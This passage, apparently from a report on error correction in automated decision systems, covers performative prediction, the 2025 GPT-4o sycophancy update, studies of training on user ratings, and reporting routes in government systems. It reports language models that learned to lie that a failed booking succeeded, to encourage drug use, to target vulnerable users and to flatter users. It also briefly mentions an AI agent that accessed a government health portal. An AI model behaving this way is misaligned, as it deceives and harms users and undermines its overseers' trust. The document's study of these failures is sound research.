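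They also proposed correcting this by discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover, at a rate equal to the district's share of patrols. If the east gets 90% of patrols, the police discard 90% of the records from there and 10% of those from the west. If both districts have equal crime, the east then adds records in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the west in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so both add them at the same rate.

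The researchers tested this correction on PredPol, the forecasting program that Los Angeles stopped using in 2020, by running 300 simulated years. The program's forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run without the correction, but centred on the right share with it, though they were still noisy. A police force could apply the correction without access to the program's workings, since it only filters the data that goes in.

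The correction assumes that officers who visit a district find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise. It also requires every district to have some chance of a visit. The correction would be useless under the rule in the table, because the west produces no new records.

### Loops outside policing

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types, according to what the decision changes.

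| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so it gets less of their speech to learn from |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it |
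| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| Model | The data for retraining | Crime records come only from districts with patrols |

The model loop is the selective labels problem occurring in training. Several loops can operate at once, and people can exploit them deliberately. For example, a loan applicant may open extra credit lines to improve her score without becoming better able to repay.

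Some feedback loops reduce errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video recommender that initially underestimated one group's interest in a video. Each recommendation produced new information about what the group's members clicked on, and the underestimate disappeared. In another simulation, users left the platform when it stopped recommending things to them, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who had stayed. The group with less initial interest shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. A developer therefore has to work out which part of the process a decision affects before concluding that more data will help.

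### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. They measure a model's error by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for one case (a person's details and what happened to them), ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E for the average over all cases. The cases come from D(θ), the population as it is once the model is in use, rather than from a fixed population as in ordinary machine learning. Changing the model therefore also changes the data used to judge it.

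One of their examples, about a biased coin, can easily be adapted to loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. The bank then starts setting interest rates according to predicted risk. Each 10 percentage points of predicted risk above 50% raises the default rate by 2 points because of the higher interest, and each 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2 points because of the lower interest.

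The bank's first model predicts that 70% of the risky group will default, and the interest the bank charges as a result pushes the default rate to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the model predicts 75%, and exactly 75% default. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would return the same model.

An auditor who compared the bank's predictions with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the bank's interest rates caused 5 percentage points of the default rate. To discover this, the bank would have to offer the ordinary interest rate to some randomly chosen risky borrowers.

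Minimising performative risk wouldn't help these borrowers either. The model with the lowest average squared error overstates the risky group's default rate, predicting about 83% when about 77% default. It still scores slightly better than the stable model (0.183 against 0.188) because harsher terms push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The formula counts only prediction errors, not harm to borrowers.

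Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data, and if the loss function has a suitable mathematical shape. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to any method of continual learning whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for a stable model converge on the one with the highest performative risk, meaning the highest expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape people's outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the truth.

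### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings of a chatbot have a different weakness. They measure approval, and users tend to approve of agreeable answers as well as correct ones. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT users. The update also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

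Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small number of people who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for a while but had no pre-release test for it.

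OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' unease because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described this as the wrong call. The experts' feedback was scarce and vague, but it reflected the error, whereas the plentiful user ratings improved as the error got worse.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. By these dates the correction delay was about five days, less than the week that Dai and colleagues give.

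OpenAI's two posts explain the cause slightly differently. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post gives figures for the ratings or the A/B tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much users preferred the new version.

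OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It had already said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might catch harms that appear after the rating, although people can stay satisfied for months with an adviser whose mistakes always favour them.

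### Experiments in training on approval

Researchers had described the danger five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rated supportive responses positively, and the model came to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few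 rounds of training, and also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models.

The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers designed its settings so that harmful responses would win approval. It shows what can happen when a system is trained on such approval, but not how common that approval is.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from real users of Meta's AI chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users could mark a response with a heart, called a Love Reaction, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a second model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

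Giving hearts more weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score, and both versions scored lower on safety. The most visible change was a more "bubbly" tone. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. The results support this claim better for the version with the smaller weight, which lost little helpfulness.

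Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people rate a model higher when it is more accurate. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and then pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the version told to agree with users 8.7%. About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a milder agreeable one, to discuss policy questions or get comments on an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Their ratings of the ordinary version and the two agreeable ones did not differ significantly.

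The ratings showed no detectable difference even though accuracy fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were discussing topics like the four-day week, where there were few factual errors to notice. With about 50 people per version in each study, a small difference could also have gone undetected.

Many people choose a flattering AI system even when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that wording the question differently would have changed which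 system most people chose.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that people generally reward flattery. It uses three large datasets of human choices between AI responses to measure how often the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged helpfulness, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

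The gap for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Sycophancy also had a source unrelated to ratings. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

This evidence weakens the case that ratings cause all sycophancy. Training on ratings is still a concern, because it can amplify even a small average preference, as happened with the hearts at Meta.

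### When user ratings help

Ratings have some advantages over a panel of experts. They cost the provider almost nothing, arrive within hours and come from people with real tasks. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Ratings also contain information about quality. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, new users who gave more thumbs-downs were less likely to still be active a week or two later.

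Developers could also use predicted hearts to spot an unpopular version of Meta's model before releasing it. Across ten versions, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, none of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts. A model that is trained this way can get more hearts by saying goodbye affectionately, so a rise in hearts no longer implies better answers.

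Feedback also depends on whether users can recognise the error at the time. Someone who asks for a shorter email can see at once whether it is shorter, but the simulated travellers could not see that their booking had failed. Users also dislike being refused, even when the refusal is right. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor penalised valid refusals, and filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model built from everyday conversations, reports better results from checking whether a refusal was justified before counting the user's displeasure against it. Its reward model also improved with feedback from more users.

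How an organisation collects ratings can change what they measure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a representative range of people and checking that the data doesn't reward agreement when the user is wrong. Han and colleagues advise using heart reactions to approve a new version only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. OpenAI had some such checks in April 2025 but let users' approval outweigh its experts' doubts.

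### A rating that is right about most people

Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's users give a thumbs-up only to good advice. The other 2% are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up to any encouragement, even of plans that will hurt them. An honest version of the chatbot gets a thumbs-up from 80% of the first group and 20% of the vulnerable users, an average of 78.8%. A second version treats the first group the same way but encourages the vulnerable users, 95% of whom approve, which raises the average to 80.3%. An A/B test with 10,000 people on each version would probably show a statistically significant increase in approval for the second version.

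A signal this accurate is good enough for many purposes. If a developer compares the honest version with one that gives everybody worse advice, the worse version will correctly get a lower average rating. But when two versions differ only in how they treat the vulnerable group, the more harmful one gets the higher average rating. Ratings can therefore be accurate for one change to a system and misleading for another, and the share of honest raters isn't enough to tell which.

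Williams and colleagues tested this case with simulated users. When only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background information and encouraged them, while treating the rest appropriately. Training produced this targeting because the other users would have rated harmful encouragement poorly. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, and 2% of them would be ten million people, although the 2% was a setting in the experiment and not an estimate.

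*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a similar exchange from the GPT-4o episode, reported by Bloomberg. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. A person who really had the disorder might have given that response a thumbs-up.

Neither breaking the ratings down by group nor counting complaints would expose the problem, because the vulnerable group would appear delighted. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect it in the experiment, where the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores of models trained on the drug-taking and similar conversations but did little to reduce their harmful behaviour.

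Williams and colleagues had more success when they used a separate AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, though no version of this filter worked in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model still steered users away from booking. The researchers suggest inspecting suspect conversations of the kind used in training. In these, an independent judge can recognise open encouragement of drug use or violence regardless of the user's rating, but it was much less reliable when the manipulation was subtle, as when the model asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

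## Getting a report to the party that can act on it

Even an accurate report can correct an error only if it reaches a party able to change what caused it. The easiest party to contact is often someone else, such as a helpline or the officer at a border desk.

The right recipient for a report depends on what caused the error. Suppose a benefit office treats a single payment of back wages as monthly income. If a clerk typed the payment into the wrong box, the clerk's own team can fix it. If the software contains a wrong rule, perhaps only the supplier can change it. If the software correctly applies a badly worded statute, the legislature has to act. The claimant gets the same letter and calls the same number in every case, so she can't tell whose mistake it was. The office has to work out who should receive her report.

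Some errors should be reported to two parties, because one can stop the harm quickly and the other can remove its cause. A report also needs enough detail for the recipient to find the fault.

### No route: the Helios border system

On 2 October 2024 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, replaced its border information platform with Helios. According to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*, Helios lets border officers search watchlist information held in separately maintained systems. An officer still decides whether to stop a traveller, but a wrong watchlist entry can be the reason for the stop.

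Under the Home Office's old platform, a dedicated team corrected wrong entries in real time. Users of its replacement, Helios, cannot amend a record themselves and have to ask the owner of the original data to do it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, reprimanded the Home Office for launching Helios without a proper way to make such requests. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that between 2 and 11 October, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old platform's correction team, which could no longer change the records.

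Staff were also told to leave out personal information when they reported an inaccuracy. A request to correct an entry about a person is no use if it doesn't identify them, though the instruction may have been meant to protect privacy. The ICO found that the instruction made it "virtually impossible" to supply the information needed for a correction. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported inaccuracies because they did not know how.

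The Home Office introduced a temporary online form on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. Officers identify a case by a unique reference number, and staff triage and investigate the report, then correct or delete the record where appropriate. The reference number solves the privacy problem because investigators can use it to find the right record without officers having to write out anyone's details. By March 2026, officers had filed more than 6,500 reports, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

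The 87 requests in the first ten days averaged about nine a day. The form brought in between 41 and 51 a day, depending on when in March the Home Office counted. This shows that reports had been scarce even though thousands of records were wrong and officers could recognise many of them. Most of the reports were also useful. About three quarters led to a removal, assuming each removal answered one report.

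The comparison does not show that the form made officers five times as likely to report an error. The 87 requests went to a single team in the first days of a new system, and the ICO gives no count of the requests that staff sent elsewhere or in the following year. Officers may have had a year of uncorrected entries to report when the form opened, which would have inflated the later figure. The ICO's investigation may also have led managers to encourage reporting.

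Monthly figures would help distinguish between these explanations. If the reports mostly came from a backlog, the number should fall as officers work through it, whereas a steady number would suggest that new errors keep arriving. Even then, the Home Office would need to know how many travellers were wrongly stopped before and after the change, which the number of deleted records doesn't show.

None of the travellers has complained to the Home Office, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border*. The ICO explains that the Home Office may never have told them the real cause of their detention. Border officers were therefore the main people in a position to report these errors, and for a year they had no effective way to do so.

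### Wrong route: New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has an official route for complaints about automated hiring tools, but most people who tested it by phone reached the wrong place. Local Law 144 requires employers that use these tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit.

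In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called 311, the city's general hotline, and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, gives the number of test calls as 12, so three got through. It also reports that the department received two complaints in two years.

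Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that hotline staff often sent the test callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The employer could have fixed the breach by commissioning an audit, but a candidate who believes an employer is ignoring the law needs someone who can compel it to comply, and she may not want to identify herself to a company she hopes will hire her. Staff didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the misrouting would not have shown up in the city's figures.

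Bad routing can explain only part of the low number of complaints. If a quarter of callers get through, two complaints suggest about eight attempts. That quarter comes from a sample of only 12 calls, so the true share could be anywhere between about 5.5% and 57%. Even at the low end, two complaints would suggest only about 36 attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. Most candidates with grounds for complaint probably never tried, perhaps because nobody had told them that a tool was involved.

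The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints received through a route this poor would be weak evidence about compliance. The department had also reviewed 32 companies that published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Although these were unproven and several may belong to the same company, the difference suggests that the department could miss a violation even when it had the evidence.

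The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will clarify the filing instructions, train staff across its divisions and track complaints from start to finish. It declined to research why so few people complain.

The city could cheaply check whether these repairs work by repeating the test calls. If twelve new calls all reached the department, the city could be 95% confident that at least 78% of such calls get through. Any organisation with a complaints line can run the same test without waiting for a real complaint to go missing.

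### No escalation: New Zealand's winter payments

In New Zealand, the warnings reached the responsible ministry within days but stayed at the wrong level there for more than three months. The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) pays pensioners a Winter Energy Payment to help with heating bills. The *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, in force since 2 March 2026, requires the ministry to check at least once a year that people who get certain other payments still qualify. If they don't respond in time, the ministry suspends their assistance. *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), from the AI-powered news site News Wire, says the bill's explanatory note described plans for automated decision-making to run parts of these reviews.

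The ministry never meant the winter payment to depend on the checks, but the law did not exempt it. A pensioner who missed a check on her disability allowance could therefore lose her winter payment as well. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that 16,270 people were affected, all of them on New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or a Veteran's Pension.

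Winter payments began on 28 April 2026, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. On 30 April a staff member asked why some clients in the new review process had lost their payments. Over the next three months, other staff, clients and MPs' offices asked the same question. The ministry's review, quoted in the Otago Daily Times, says they were told the system was operating as intended under the legislation, "which was technically correct". Senior leaders did not hear of the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first query.

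The review gives two reasons for the delay. The queries looked like individual clients' concerns, and the ministry did not identify a wider pattern. The answer that staff kept receiving probably made both problems worse. It addressed whether the payments had stopped in accordance with the law, but the person asking wanted to know whether they should have stopped at all. Anyone with a copy of the law can answer the legal question, but answering the other requires someone who knows what the policy was for. Once a busy helpdesk has answered the legal question correctly, it has a reason to close the query. The US veterans' agency missed the same distinction in its quality checks on automated decisions.

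Once the leaders knew, the ministry acted quickly. It told the minister, Louise Upston, the same day, a Thursday. The Otago Daily Times' *Louise Upston refuses to apologise after benefits wrongly suspended* reports that she later said the problem was resolved by Saturday morning. A later count found two groups of people the ministry had missed. A minister's attention probably sped up the work, so the same repair might have taken longer in May. Senior leaders could restore the payments without waiting for Parliament, which still needed to amend the law to remove the cause.

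The delay affected almost everyone who lost money. The ministry first counted 14,862 people whose winter payments were affected between 1 May and 7 August, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’*. That period starts the day after the first query. Only about 4,000 to 6,000 cases still needed repair on 13 August, so many of these people had their payments back before the leaders intervened. This suggests that the ministry was correcting thousands of cases, or that clients were completing their checks, while the rule that caused the suspensions stayed in place.

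Among the review's recommendations is better monitoring of complaints and emerging risks after a change takes effect. A simple version would be a rule for escalation. For example, if staff ask the same question three times in a week, the query could go automatically to the official responsible for the policy, who must say whether the result is what the policy intended. Such a rule would also spare frontline staff from having to judge whether a problem is important enough to bother a senior manager. (The statistical methods for spotting a pattern in such queries are those described earlier for reports of harm.)

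### Legal duties to report between organisations

When reports don't reach the right people within an organisation, its managers can fix the problem. But when a deployer uses software that a provider built, neither can order the other to pass on reports. For instance, a hospital that collects clinicians' complaints about its appointment software may have no obligation to send them to the developer. A contract or a law can create that obligation.

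The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) lays out a chain that runs from the deployer to the provider and on to a regulator. It covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in recruitment, public benefits and border control. Suppose an employer uses a résumé screener from an outside supplier:

1. Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the screener in use and, where relevant, pass information to the supplier.
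2. Under Article 72, the supplier must have a plan for collecting and analysing such information for as long as the screener is in use.
3. If the employer has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the screener and tell both the supplier and the national regulator without undue delay.
4. If the employer identifies a "serious incident", it must immediately tell the supplier first, and then any importer or distributor and the regulator.
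5. Under Article 73, the supplier must report the serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened, investigate the cause and take corrective action.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A screener that unlawfully rejected women could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but one that misread a few employment dates probably wouldn't, so reports of those errors would reach the supplier only through the looser duties in Articles 26 and 72.

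This chain does not yet bind the employer or the supplier. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most will start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Separately, Article 55 has since August 2025 required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

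American states have focused on the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events after a model's release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm. They added that existing regulators might be able to handle many of the problems such reports uncover. The governor requested the study, which took no position on any particular bill.

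California passed SB 53 later that year. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The definition is narrow, covering events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act creates a similar reporting duty, which starts on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

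| Law | Who must tell whom | Deadline | In effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer tells provider, then regulator | Immediately after identifying a serious incident | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider tells national regulator | 15 days after learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious infrastructure disruption | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
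| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a highly capable general-purpose model tells the AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer tells a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |

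These deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident or decides that one has happened, not when the error begins. A short deadline therefore helps little if staff know about a problem but senior leaders do not. In New Zealand, a member of staff noticed the suspended payments on 30 April. If a 72-hour deadline had started only once senior leaders recognised the problem, the ministry could have met it by reporting on 16 August.

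The thresholds also exclude most of the errors that ordinary decision systems make. More than 16,000 people lost money, but the largest arrears payment to any household that lost its winter payment was NZ$468.21, so no single case would have looked like a serious incident judged by the amount. A duty that also took into account the number of people affected would be better at catching this kind of error.

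### When the affected party learns last

The incident-reporting duties in the table require reports to authorities, but none requires the provider to tell the people or organisations harmed by an incident. The European law does require deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that the system is being used on them, which would help them suspect an error but would not tell them that one had occurred.

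An affected organisation may be the only party that can limit the damage. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia that its agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as operating websites, as well as producing text.) OpenAI can restrict what its agent does, but only a portal's operators can examine its logs, close the opening that the agent used and work out whose records might be involved. If a provider fixes its own system before notifying the affected organisations, they remain exposed in the meantime.

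One reason to delay a notice briefly is that an early warning can be wrong. Another is that a public warning can reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a private notice from the organisation that runs the affected system. When details are uncertain, the European law lets a provider send an incomplete first report and add to it later, and a provider could do the same for an affected party.

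### Reports from outside researchers

Independent researchers often find faults in general-purpose AI models that neither the provider nor its customers have noticed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the routes for reporting these faults are far less developed than those for reporting software security flaws. Some researchers tell a single company, some post their findings online, and others say nothing because they fear the provider will close their account or sue them.

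The paper proposes that researchers report flaws on a standard form, with details such as the system's version, what happened and how to reproduce it. Providers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone who needs it.

A coordinator would be useful because many flaws affect more than one model. A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards may well get past another's, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the rest exposed. The company may also have supplied its model to hundreds of deployers, who could add their own protections while they wait for a repair, but a researcher is unlikely to know who they all are. The Helios officers had a smaller version of this problem, because any of several bodies could own a wrong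 record.

The standard form would serve the same purpose as the Helios reference number. An engineer can do little with a report that says only "The chatbot gave dangerous advice", because they need to know which version gave the advice and what it was responding to.

Bommasani and colleagues also support protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside evaluators, known as a safe harbour. A safe harbour removes one reason for silence, but it doesn't oblige the provider to fix anything. If it covered any conduct in the name of research, it could protect someone who copied customers' private data, so Longpre and colleagues pair it with rules for how researchers should behave.

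### Can a recipient have too many reports?

An open channel may bring in more reports than its recipient can read. This happened to the Home Office with eVisas, the online records that replaced many UK immigration documents at the end of 2024. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* describes court evidence from one of the department's officials. The public submitted 116,011 eVisa enquiries between April and October 2025, or more than 16,000 a month. In November, the department's visa and immigration helpline took 41,000 calls.

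These figures aren't a count of incorrect eVisas. Some people may have wanted help with a password, and others may have called five times about one mistake. The Home Office says that the vast majority of the more than ten million eVisas cause no problems. It refused one request from lawyers or journalists for figures on errors because, it said, extracting the information would cost too much. A department that recorded the type of problem when each enquiry arrived could have answered with a simple count.

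New Zealand's annual checks show that a flood of reports can hurt people directly. Apart from the missing exemption for winter payments, the ministry badly underestimated the work involved. It expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, which staff would then have to assess, but around 80% did. Fewer people than expected used the online forms, and a fault in email notifications led more people to contact the ministry.

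The replies had reached the right office, but staff could not read them all before the deadline for suspension, so some people who had done everything the ministry asked lost their payments. The backlog affected 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 who received supplementary payments, with some overlap between the groups. To identify them, the ministry had to go through 51,000 client files individually.

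Extra staff would have helped, and the ministry did eventually assign more. It could also have stopped the countdown as soon as a reply arrived, so that no payment lapsed while the reply waited to be read. The ministry would have overpaid some people for a few more weeks and might not have recovered all the money, but most of the cost of the backlog would have fallen on the organisation that caused it.

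### How triage works

Triage means sorting reports by urgency before investigating any of them. Suppose an office receives 400 reports a week, 40 of which are urgent. Investigating one report takes an hour, and the staff have 100 hours a week. If they take the reports in order of arrival, they investigate 100 of the 400, and on average only ten of those are urgent.

Now suppose that somebody first spends two minutes on each report. This takes about 13 hours and leaves time for 86 investigations. The quick look is imperfect. It picks out 80% of the urgent reports, and wrongly marks 15% of the others as urgent:

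- Urgent reports picked out: 40 × 0.80 = 32
- Other reports marked urgent: 360 × 0.15 = 54
- Total to investigate: 32 + 54 = 86

The office investigates fewer reports than before, but deals with 32 urgent ones instead of ten.

Even with triage, the office still leaves 314 reports uninvestigated every week, including eight urgent ones that the quick look missed. If it never investigates any of these reports, it won't find out what kinds of urgent report it tends to overlook. Investigating a few of them at random each week would show this, but it would take a few hours that could have gone to cases already marked urgent.

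Grouping reports saves more work than ranking them when many have the same cause. If 300 of the 400 reports concern one faulty rule, the office can investigate a handful, report the rule to whoever can change it, and use the other reports as a list of people to repay. New Zealand's senior leaders needed only one message about the thousands of queries on winter payments, giving their number and explaining that the law might be producing a result nobody had intended.

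Ranking by urgency can work against this kind of grouping. A missing NZ$300 looks minor next to the loss of someone's entire benefit, so a clerk who judges each report separately will rank it near the bottom every time. A triage system therefore needs to count low-priority reports by type, even when nobody has time to investigate them.

The risk of receiving too many reports can also be exaggerated. The Helios form brought in over 6,500 reports in about five months, and most appear to have led to the removal of a wrong record. Border officers are trained and can compare a record with the traveller in front of them, so a channel open to the public would probably attract more mistaken reports. But New York's department had received two complaints in two years when it cited limited resources as a reason to rely mainly on complaints. It could have improved the hotline considerably before receiving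 more complaints than it could read.

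## Who has the authority to change a decision or the system

An office can read every report it receives and still correct nothing if its staff lack the authority to change outcomes. Authority requires both permission under the law, a contract or an employer's rules and the access, time and tools to make the change.

Officials in Australia's welfare system had the legal power to spare job seekers from losing their payments, but could not use it in practice. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people on income support must complete set activities. A 2022 law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of people who didn't. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody added this decision to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. It cancelled the payments of 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024,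 according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the software had constrained officials from using their discretion.

### Four levels of authority

The weakest form of authority is the power to override the system, which means replacing its output in a single case. The strongest is the power to switch the system off.

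| Level | What changes | Who usually holds the power | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One decision | Front-line worker, supervisor or appeals officer | The law or the software gives staff no way to replace the result |
| Rule or threshold | The treatment of everyone in a category | The deployer's managers, or a legislature if the rule is in a statute | The staff who see the errors don't set the rule |
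| Model or data | How the system calculates its output | The provider | The deployer answers for decisions made with software it can't alter |
| Stop | Whether the system runs at all | The deployer's leaders, a regulator or a court | They hear of the error late, or have nothing to put in the system's place |

A person can hold one of these powers without the others. A minister who can switch off a benefit system may have no quick way to restore one claimant's payment. The border officers using Helios could let a traveller pass but could not correct the record.

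Some influential bodies have none of these four powers. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), the Ombudsman can make recommendations when an agency's actions have been unlawful, unreasonable or unjust, and can ask how the agency intends to respond. He cannot change a decision himself.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

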